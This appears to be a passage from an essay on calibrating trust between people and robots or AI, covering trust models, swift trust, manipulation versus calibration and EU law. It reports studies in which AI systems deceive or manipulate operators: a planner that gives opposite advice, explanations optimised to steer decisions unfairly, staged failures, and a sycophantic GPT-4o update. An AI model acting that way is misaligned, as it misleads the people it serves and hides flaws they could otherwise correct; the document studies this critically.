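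*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) divides artificial trust into competence, whether a person can do the task, and willingness, whether the person will do it. Willingness can depend on the task, since a person may avoid one that is dull, tiring or far away.

The distinction between competence and willingness affects what the machine should do. Suppose an operator attempts only half of the equipment checks assigned to her but succeeds at 90 percent of those she attempts, so she successfully completes 45 percent of the total. A robot that recorded only this last figure might offer her training she doesn't need. If it estimated her competence and willingness separately, it could take over the checks and leave her the work she prefers.

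Such decisions affect her trust in the robot. She may be grateful, or she may resent it for deciding what she is willing to do. Centeio Jorge and colleagues designed an experiment to investigate this. In simulated rescue missions, one version of an agent ignores the person's preferences, another uses them to divide the tasks, and a third also explains the division before the first mission. In every version, the person can change the division before the second mission.

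A machine's trust in a person, called artificial trust, is harder to check than an operator's trust in a machine because there is no agreed measure of how trustworthy a person is. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore propose judging the machine's estimate by whether it improves the team's performance and the person's satisfaction and trust. This is practical, but a team could perform well while the machine underestimated one of its members. If a robot underestimates a team member's competence and takes over all the equipment checks, that person gets no chance to show that the estimate was wrong.

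### Two models in each robot

Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep two models. The "trust-out" model estimates how much the robot should trust each teammate, and the "trust-in" model estimates how much each teammate trusts the robot. In a team of five, each robot would keep eight estimates, two for each teammate.

The robot needs both models because one event can affect them differently. Suppose an operator stops a robot just before it drives into a hole that its sensors missed. Her intervention suggests she trusts the robot less, so the trust-in estimate should fall. It also shows she noticed a danger the robot missed, so the trust-out estimate should rise.

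The two models also call for different responses. If the trust-in estimate falls because an operator delegates less, overrides the robot more or keeps her distance, the robot might try to repair her trust. If the trust-out estimate falls because a teammate has broken a regulation, the robot might monitor that teammate more closely.

Neither model estimates how much trust a robot itself deserves. A robot's trust-in estimate corresponds to H, so it still needs an estimate of M to know whether an operator's trust is too high or too low. Its teammates could help. If a second robot sees the first miss its targets, the second robot's trust-out estimate provides evidence about the first that is independent of the first robot's self-assessment. This check would be weaker if both robots used the same software and made the same mistakes.

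Webb and Hunt propose letting robots share their estimates with nearby teammates or a command centre. They suggest calculating the estimates with a Bayesian network, the kind of model that OPTIMo uses.

### How trust passes from person to person

People also form opinions of machines they have not used. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend Guo and Yang's model to cover this. Trust is still a / (a + b), where a is evidence for the machine and b is evidence against it, but a teammate's opinion now adds evidence too:

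added evidence = weight × trust in the teammate × difference between the two opinions

The result goes to a if the teammate's opinion of the machine is higher, and to b if it is lower.

In an invented example, an operator called Ana has totals of 8 and 2 for a drone, so her trust in it is 0.80. Another operator, Ben, has just worked with the drone and tells her that his trust is 0.30, which is 0.50 lower than hers. If Ana's trust in Ben is 0.90 and the weight is 5, his opinion adds 5 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 2.25, to b, raising it from 2 to 4.25. Her trust in the drone falls to 0.65. If her trust in Ben were only 0.20, it would fall to 0.76.

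Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two simulated drones, one 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, the software randomly assigned one drone to each person. Afterwards, each person rated the drone they had used, sent the rating to their partner, and then rated the drone the partner had used.

| Drone | Typical error, own experience only | Typical error, with partner's opinion |
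|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 0.085 | 0.057 |
| 60% accurate | 0.107 | 0.082 |

Including the partner's opinion clearly improved the fit, but some improvement was almost inevitable. The fuller model had two more parameters for each person and drone, and the researchers measured its errors on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The procedure also encouraged people to use their partner's rating, because they received it just before rating the other drone.

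The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully. In the experiment, bonuses for team performance encouraged this, but in an organisation, an operator may exaggerate her trust in a robot because her commander chose it. Tielman and colleagues ask whether trust in a manager affects trust in the AI the manager introduces, and whether researchers can separate trust in an AI from trust in the people behind it.

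A commander who never sees a robot work has to rely on its operator's reports to decide how far to trust it, so an operator who over-trusts the robot can lead her to send it on missions it cannot handle. If a trust management system later corrects the operator's trust, the commander will keep her old view until someone tells her. The system therefore also has to pass corrections up the chain of command.

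A system can also mistake a person's own opinion, repeated by a teammate, for new evidence. Webb and Hunt suggest using the network of trust between teammates to calculate a "recommended trust" for two members who have not worked together, then adding this to their individual models as evidence. Suppose a commander trusts a robot only because Ana praised it. If the system treats the commander's trust as new evidence for Ana's own trust, it counts Ana's experience twice. Recording where each opinion came from would prevent this.

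### What a team average hides

Averaging these estimates into one team score can hide large gaps. If one operator over-trusts a robot by 0.30 and another under-trusts it by 0.30, the average gap is zero. Ignoring the signs prevents this cancellation, but averaging can still obscure a large gap in one pair. Four people and five robots make 20 pairs. If 19 pairs have no gap and one has a gap of 0.40, the average is 0.02, far below any threshold used so far. If that pair is about to deliver medicine together, only their gap matters for the delivery.

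Average measures of communication can also hide an isolated team member. Webb and Hunt suggest using the average number of teammates each member communicates with as evidence of how cohesive a team is. For a team of five, they give 1.5 as an example threshold, below which the network counts as "sparse". If four members all talk to each other and the fifth talks to nobody, the average is 2.4, so the network does not count as sparse even though one member is cut off.

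High average trust does not necessarily mean that a team performs well. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity. This was only a simulation, but it shows why a commander should not rank teams by their trust scores.

The team's average trust can help a commander notice a general decline, for example after an update to every robot. But to decide whom to help, the system has to examine the pairs that will work together next and give the most attention to those whose mistakes would do the most harm.

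### Teams with no shared history

Firefighters who meet an unfamiliar robot at an emergency have to decide whether to rely on it before they have seen it work. Researchers call the provisional trust they place in it "swift trust". It depends on a person's general tendency to trust, the surroundings, surface cues such as the robot's appearance, and "imported information", which is anything the person already knows or believes about such robots or their owners.

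In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Sanja Milivojevic and colleagues interviewed the 22 people who had inspected imaginary gas pipes with two robots. The researchers had recruited most of them on the spot at a public venue in Bristol. Fifteen had no experience with robots and the other seven had little.

One participant had trusted the robots because they assumed a university would not bring machines it expected to fail. Another trusted the engineers, thought the robots looked like well-made Mars rovers and had seen a demonstration. A third dismissed them as toys. Only the demonstration was direct evidence of what the robots could do. The interviews took place after the task, so the task may have affected how participants remembered their first impressions.

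Some participants also thought one robot was much faster than the other, although both had the same hardware and moved at similar speeds. Swift trust can therefore differ between machines that deserve the same trust, the opposite of the mistake people made with the four drones.

Participants whose robots stopped responding for three minutes lowered their ratings of the robots' integrity and teamwork, and their overall trust also fell. The screen first displayed "Possible communications problem", and then "Robot is unavailable" whenever someone called a robot. Participants interpreted these brief messages differently. Some thought the robots were being rude or selfish, and others assumed they had something more important to do. One participant first suspected a signal problem, but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls.

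Most participants thought a robot could repair trust by communicating or explaining itself properly. One said they would return only to "half trust" after the interruption, because the robot might cut out again. This caution was reasonable, since the robots had been unavailable for about a third of the average session.

Guo and Yang's model can represent the fragility of swift trust with small starting totals, a and b. With a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, a failure of weight 3 lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.32, but only to 0.62 when a = 8 and b = 2. The system has as little evidence about the operator as she has about the robot, so its first estimate of her trust should have a wide range. Its estimate of the trust the robot deserves can be more precise if someone has already tested that model of robot on similar work. Even one quick demonstration on the task would give both the system and the operator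 better evidence.

### Opposite errors about the same AI

Two operators may misjudge the same AI in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben can each inspect road images by hand or with a detector that is right 75 percent of the time. Ana trusts the detector to be right 90 percent of the time, and Ben 60 percent. By hand, Ana is right 80 percent of the time and Ben 50 percent. Both know their own success rates and choose the method they expect to do better, so both use the detector, which raises Ben's accuracy but lowers Ana's.

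Their average trust is 0.75, so a system that checks only the average will do nothing. A system that detects Ana's over-trust might put a warning on a shared screen. The table assumes that a warning lowers trust by 0.15 and a reassurance raises it by 0.15, to a maximum of 1.

| Message | Ana's trust | Ana's accuracy | Ben's trust | Ben's accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 75% | 0.60 | 75% | 75% |
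| Warning to both | 0.75 | 80% | 0.45 | 50% | 65% |
| Reassurance to both | 1.00 | 75% | 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| Warning to Ana, reassurance to Ben | 0.75 | 80% | 0.75 | 75% | 77.5% |

The shared warning corrects Ana's trust and improves her accuracy by five points. But it makes Ben stop using a detector that is much better than he is, which lowers his accuracy by 25 points.

Separate messages work best in the table, but teammates can compare their messages. If Ana and Ben do this, they will find that the system warned one of them about the detector and praised it to the other, and they may stop believing either message. Separate messages are impossible if the system speaks through a loudspeaker in a vehicle.

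A shared message could instead give the detector's record, such as "right on 75 of the last 100 images". This can lower Ana's trust and raise Ben's, whereas a warning lowers everyone's. If both believed the figure completely, they would make the same choices as in the last row. But they might ignore it, as most people did with the reliability indicator in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment.

The team could also change who does what. If the system had reliable estimates of both operators' skill, it could suggest that Ana inspect by hand while Ben works with the detector. This would give the same accuracy without changing anyone's trust, although Ana might ask why she should stop using a detector she thinks is better than she is.

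The system should first check whether Ana and Ben are really wrong. Perhaps Ana has worked only on dry roads, where the detector is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben only on wet ones, where it is right 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of dry and wet roads, the detector's overall accuracy is still 75 percent, but each operator's trust is perfectly calibrated for the roads they inspect. Ana is right to use the detector, and a warning that made her inspect by hand would lower her accuracy by ten percentage points.

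## Calibrating trust or manipulating it

A system that warns Ana about the detector and reassures Ben about it is trying to change what each of them believes. Whether this is calibration or manipulation depends on how the system does it. The argument for limiting its methods has three premises:

1. The system counts as successful when the trust gap is small.
2. Evidence about the AI can close the gap, and so can an improvement in the AI. But influence unrelated to evidence can close it too, such as charm, selective explanation or a staged performance.
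3. The gap looks the same in each case.

A system judged only by the gap between people's trust and the AI's trustworthiness scores equally well whether it closes that gap with evidence or with charm. Designers therefore have to limit the actions it may take as well as set its goal.

Suppose a robot deserves trust of 0.60 but its operator's trust is 0.80. The table shows three invented ways to close the gap.

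| What happens | H | M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sees that the robot succeeded in 60 of its last 100 tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| An engineer fixes the robot, which now succeeds 80 percent of the time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The robot starts speaking in a hesitant voice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row the operator has learned nothing about the robot's work, and a more fluent voice would bring the over-trust back.

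Benk and Sokol warn that the gap can also close because the standard for judging the AI has changed. If a delivery robot's messages convince the operator that an hour's delay doesn't matter, late deliveries start to count as successes. M then rises even though the robot is no faster.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust "warranted" if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the AI better or worse would change the person's trust. In their example, someone trusts an AI because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a developer with a large budget may produce both. But this person's trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change.

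Trust can therefore be at the right level and still be unwarranted. The operator who lowered her trust to 0.60 because of a hesitant voice now has trust that matches the robot's performance, but it may not continue to match if that performance changes, because she based it on the voice.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust arises when a person understands how the AI reaches its decisions and considers that reasoning sound. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the AI's behaviour, as seen in its track record or test results. This trust is warranted only if the earlier tasks or tests resemble the work ahead, so a driving record from dry roads does not justify trust on wet roads.

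A trust management system could pass the causal test without giving the operator any evidence. Suppose it makes the robot's voice more hesitant whenever M falls. Making the robot worse would then lower the operator's trust, as the definition requires, but only because its voice changed. If the system's estimate of M were wrong, she would have no way to notice.

A second test is whether the action would still work if the operator knew what the system was doing and why. An accurate record would still be informative, but a hesitant voice would probably have little effect if she knew that software had selected it to make her doubt the robot.

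### A warning, an apology and a deliberate failure

An accurate warning passes both tests. "Half of all storm inspections are wrong" is true and relevant to the operator's next decision. It would be just as useful if she knew the system showed it because she trusted the drone too much.

True messages can still mislead if the system presents only one side. The explanations in *Adjust for Trust* improved decisions on average, but people with low trust saw only reasons to believe the AI, even when it was wrong. A more even-handed system would make the opposing reasons easy to find, even if that made the explanations less effective.

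An apology is harder to classify as calibration or manipulation. In Hou's example, the late robot explains the delay and expresses regret. Only the explanation is evidence about the robot, although the apology does show that its software registered the delay. Few people are deceived when a ticket machine displays "sorry", but the danger is that a designer will test many apologies and keep whichever raises trust most.

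An experiment could measure this danger by giving one group the explanation alone and another the explanation with an apology. If trust rose more in the second group, the apology would have raised trust without adding evidence about punctuality. A system that used the apology anyway would need to check that it did not cause over-trust.

A deliberate failure is the clearest case of manipulation. When the simulated robot dropped bottles so that a person would stop it from moving a wine glass, it gave her false evidence about how well it handled bottles. This made her trust in the robot more accurate for the glass but less accurate for bottles. The trick also depended on secrecy, because drops she knew were deliberate would reveal nothing about the robot's grip. If the system calculated M from the robot's record, the staged drops would also lower M.

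Planting errors is not always manipulative. If an operator agrees in advance to be tested with images that contain known defects, she knows the purpose of the test, and the planted images do not enter the AI's record.

### A robot that gives the opposite advice

A planner can end up manipulating people without being instructed to deceive them. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans for danger and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat.

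The more the person trusts the robot, the more likely she is to follow its advice. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what she does when she doesn't follow it. She ignores the robot and uses her own judgement in the "disuse" model, and does the opposite of what it recommends in the "reverse psychology" model.

Using the simulation's penalties for injury and lost time, a site with a threat costs 61 points if she wears the gear and 110 if she doesn't. Suppose her trust is 0.20, she does the opposite of any advice she rejects, and the robot is certain there is a threat. The expected costs are:

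Honest advice: 0.20 × 61 + 0.80 × 110 = 100.2

Opposite advice: 0.80 × 61 + 0.20 × 110 = 70.8

The robot therefore does better by telling her not to wear the gear. When she finds the threat, she sees that the robot was wrong and trusts it even less, which makes opposite advice more effective at the next site. The planner learns to lower her trust in the same way that it would otherwise learn to raise it.

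To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added a reward for advice that turned out to be right, since such advice raises trust. The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. Scores are negative because missions can only lose points, and a score closer to zero is better.

| What the robot's planner assumes | Score if she does the opposite | Score if she uses her own judgement | Final trust |
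|---|---|---|---|
| She does the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| She does the opposite, with the added reward | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| She uses her own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people really do the opposite, manipulation raises the score by 110 points compared with the planner in the last row, which has no incentive to manipulate them. If they use their own judgement instead, manipulation lowers it by 98 points. A designer who is unsure how people behave therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to prefer honest advice.

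The added reward is only a partial remedy. It is worth about 30 points at the first site but almost nothing by the last, where the planner still manipulates the person when her trust is low. It also rewards rising trust even when the person already trusts the robot enough. When initial trust was high, at 0.67, the reward hardly affected the score. It would be simpler to require the robot to recommend what its own estimate of the danger supports, and this rule would apply at every site.

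Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but their simulations had no human participants and so do not show that people respond to robots in this way. The simulations do show that a false or incomplete model of the operator can lead a planner to rate deception as good teamwork.

### Explanations designed to steer decisions

Experiments show that an explanation can easily change a person's decision without informing it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recruited people online to make judgements with an AI's advice. The four tasks were to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, predict whether a defendant would reoffend, detect bias in text, and detect toxic language in text. Each piece of advice came with scores that supposedly showed how much each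 feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

The researchers recorded 15 decisions from each of 272 people and trained a small neural network for each task to predict people's decisions. The networks were right 65 to 79 percent of the time. A program then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but the program had no access to the AI and was not designed to represent its reasoning.

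In the harmful version, the researchers tried to make decisions less fair, for example by steering people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, decisions were significantly less fair on at least one measure than those made by people who saw explanations from two standard methods. The evidence was weaker in the fourth task, which involved toxic language.

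In the helpful version, the program steered people towards an answer that combined a person's independent judgement with the AI's. Accuracy improved significantly in three tasks, but not in the toxic language task, where people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

People rated both kinds of manipulated explanation about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, and might have noticed the manipulation if they had seen a standard one for comparison. But an operator in real work would usually have no comparison either.

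The helpful version is more troubling for a trust management system. It made people better at deciding when to accept the AI's advice, which is the purpose of such a system, but it did so with invented reasons. Judging the system by people's decisions instead of the trust gap would therefore not remove the problem. The person also loses the ability to correct a mistake, because if the target answer is wrong, an honest explanation may reveal a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but an explanation optimised to produce agreement will tend to hide it.

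### Approval without merit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

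The update generally did well in formal evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It now says it will block a release over such concerns even when user tests look good.

A trust management system that learned from operators' reactions which messages raise trust would be open to the same error, although OpenAI was not running such a system and approval is not the same as trust. Agreeing with an operator may raise her trust more easily than being right. The withdrawn update also suggests that designers should not rely on operators' satisfaction alone to check a system's methods, because the people it pleases are in a poor position to notice the problem.

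### Limits on what the system may do

Hou's exclusion of blame and denial rules out some dishonest messages, but it does not cover a charming voice, a one-sided explanation or a deliberate failure. If designers applied it mechanically, it could also rule out honest messages. For example, when someone has jammed the GPS signal, a message that attributes the delay to jamming is accurate, even though it blames somebody.

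A better rule would let the system say only what its evidence supports, and would forbid it to stage a success or failure or to omit a known fact that would change the operator's decision. Training would have to reward explanations for describing the AI accurately, not only for how the operator responds. People, rather than the AI, would set the standard for success before a mission and decide whether to change it.

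Disclosure would make these limits easier to enforce. Before work starts, the operator should learn that the system estimates her trust, which signals it uses and how it may respond. She should also be able to see the reason for each message, such as "You have accepted 20 results without opening an image, and the detector is less accurate in rain." She could then correct a mistaken estimate. Disclosure does not make every method acceptable, though, because an operator who has agreed to "adaptive explanations" has not necessarily agreed to false ones.

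Designers can test for warranted trust before deployment by giving comparable groups the same kinds of message about two versions of a robot, one right 60 percent of the time and one right 90 percent. Trust should end up higher in the group with the more accurate robot. Designers should then repeat the test with the system's changes of tone switched off, to rule out the hesitant-voice trick. If the difference between the groups disappears, it came from tone rather than from evidence of the robot's accuracy.

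### Monitoring the operator

A trust management system has to monitor the operator even if it never deceives her. A heart-rate sensor used to estimate trust may also reveal illness, and a microphone that records what she says to a robot may also record what she says about her manager. She may agree to this monitoring for her own safety but not to her employer using the data for other purposes.

Employers and suppliers could find many other uses for a trust estimate. A manager might mark down an employee who checks the AI too often, or choose people for redundancy because they resist automation. After an accident, a supplier might cite a high H as proof that the operator was careless, even if its own M had been too high. Since H may be wrong, using it this way could punish people for errors in the software.

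Operators who expect such consequences may change their behaviour. An operator who thinks low trust will harm her career may accept results she doubts, and one who fears blame for over-trust may open every image without looking at it, much as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel. Both behaviours make H less accurate, and accepting doubtful results also makes the work less safe. Keeping individual estimates out of performance reviews would therefore protect the system's accuracy as well as the operator.

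The data also needs protection from outsiders. Li and Yin warn that others could use records of how people respond to AI to build models for manipulating those people. Each of Li and Yin's networks used 630 to 1,200 decisions. An operator who approves one result a minute would make that many in 11 to 20 hours, although a model of one person might need more or less data than a model of many people.

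Deleting everything immediately would make abuse harder to detect, because an auditor needs to know what the system told an operator, why, and whether it was true. A reasonable compromise would be to delete raw heart-rate and voice recordings quickly but keep the messages, and the estimates that prompted them, for a limited period. The operator should be able to see the same log, especially if anyone might use it against her.

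### What EU law says

The European Union's AI Act addresses several of these problems but has no specific rules for trust management. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amending law did not suspend the bans that already applied.

| Rules | Date of application |
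|---|---|
| Bans, including those on manipulation and on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk AI that stands alone, in fields such as employment and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fines for breaking the bans have been possible since 2 August 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

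The first ban covers subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

Steering people towards unfair predictions about defendants could meet these conditions if courts used the predictions. Using invented explanations to steer people towards better answers probably would not, because significant harm is hard to identify. So the Act permits some methods that the argument about trust gaps would rule out.

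Another part of *Article 5* bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It is unsettled whether trust counts as an emotion. If trust is an attitude based on beliefs about performance, as in Lee and See's account, it looks unlike anger or joy. But de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity "an emotional resource", so estimating it comes much closer to inferring an emotion. To estimate trust, a system may also have to infer frustration, which is more plainly an emotion.

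Whether the rules apply also depends on the signals a system uses, because Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Counting how often an operator accepts a recommendation is therefore less likely to fall under the rules than analysing her face, voice or skin conductance. The definition includes intentions but the workplace ban mentions only emotions, so a system that inferred from an operator's heart rate that she intended to rely on a robot might be high-risk without being banned.

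The safety exception could apply to a system that protects firefighters from over-trusting a robot. It would be harder to invoke for a chatbot that monitors recruiters' voices to get them to use it more. Designers who want to avoid this uncertainty can estimate trust from users' choices and voluntary ratings, but they will have fewer signals.

Data protection law applies whichever way regulators answer this question. The amended Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation unaffected, so an employer that avoided the word "emotion" would still face limits on how it used trust data.

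The Act deals with over-trust most directly in Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. After the Omnibus, this duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The article does not require anyone to measure trust and does not mention under-trust. A provider might try to comply with training or a permanent notice, although the drone experiments suggest that a constant display can fail to change behaviour.

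None of these rules applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which Article 2(3) excludes from the Act. A European army could therefore deploy a system like Hou's without meeting them. The Act would apply if a fire brigade used the same system for civilian rescues. For purely military use, limits on manipulation have to come from other law, the armed forces' own rules or the contract with the supplier.
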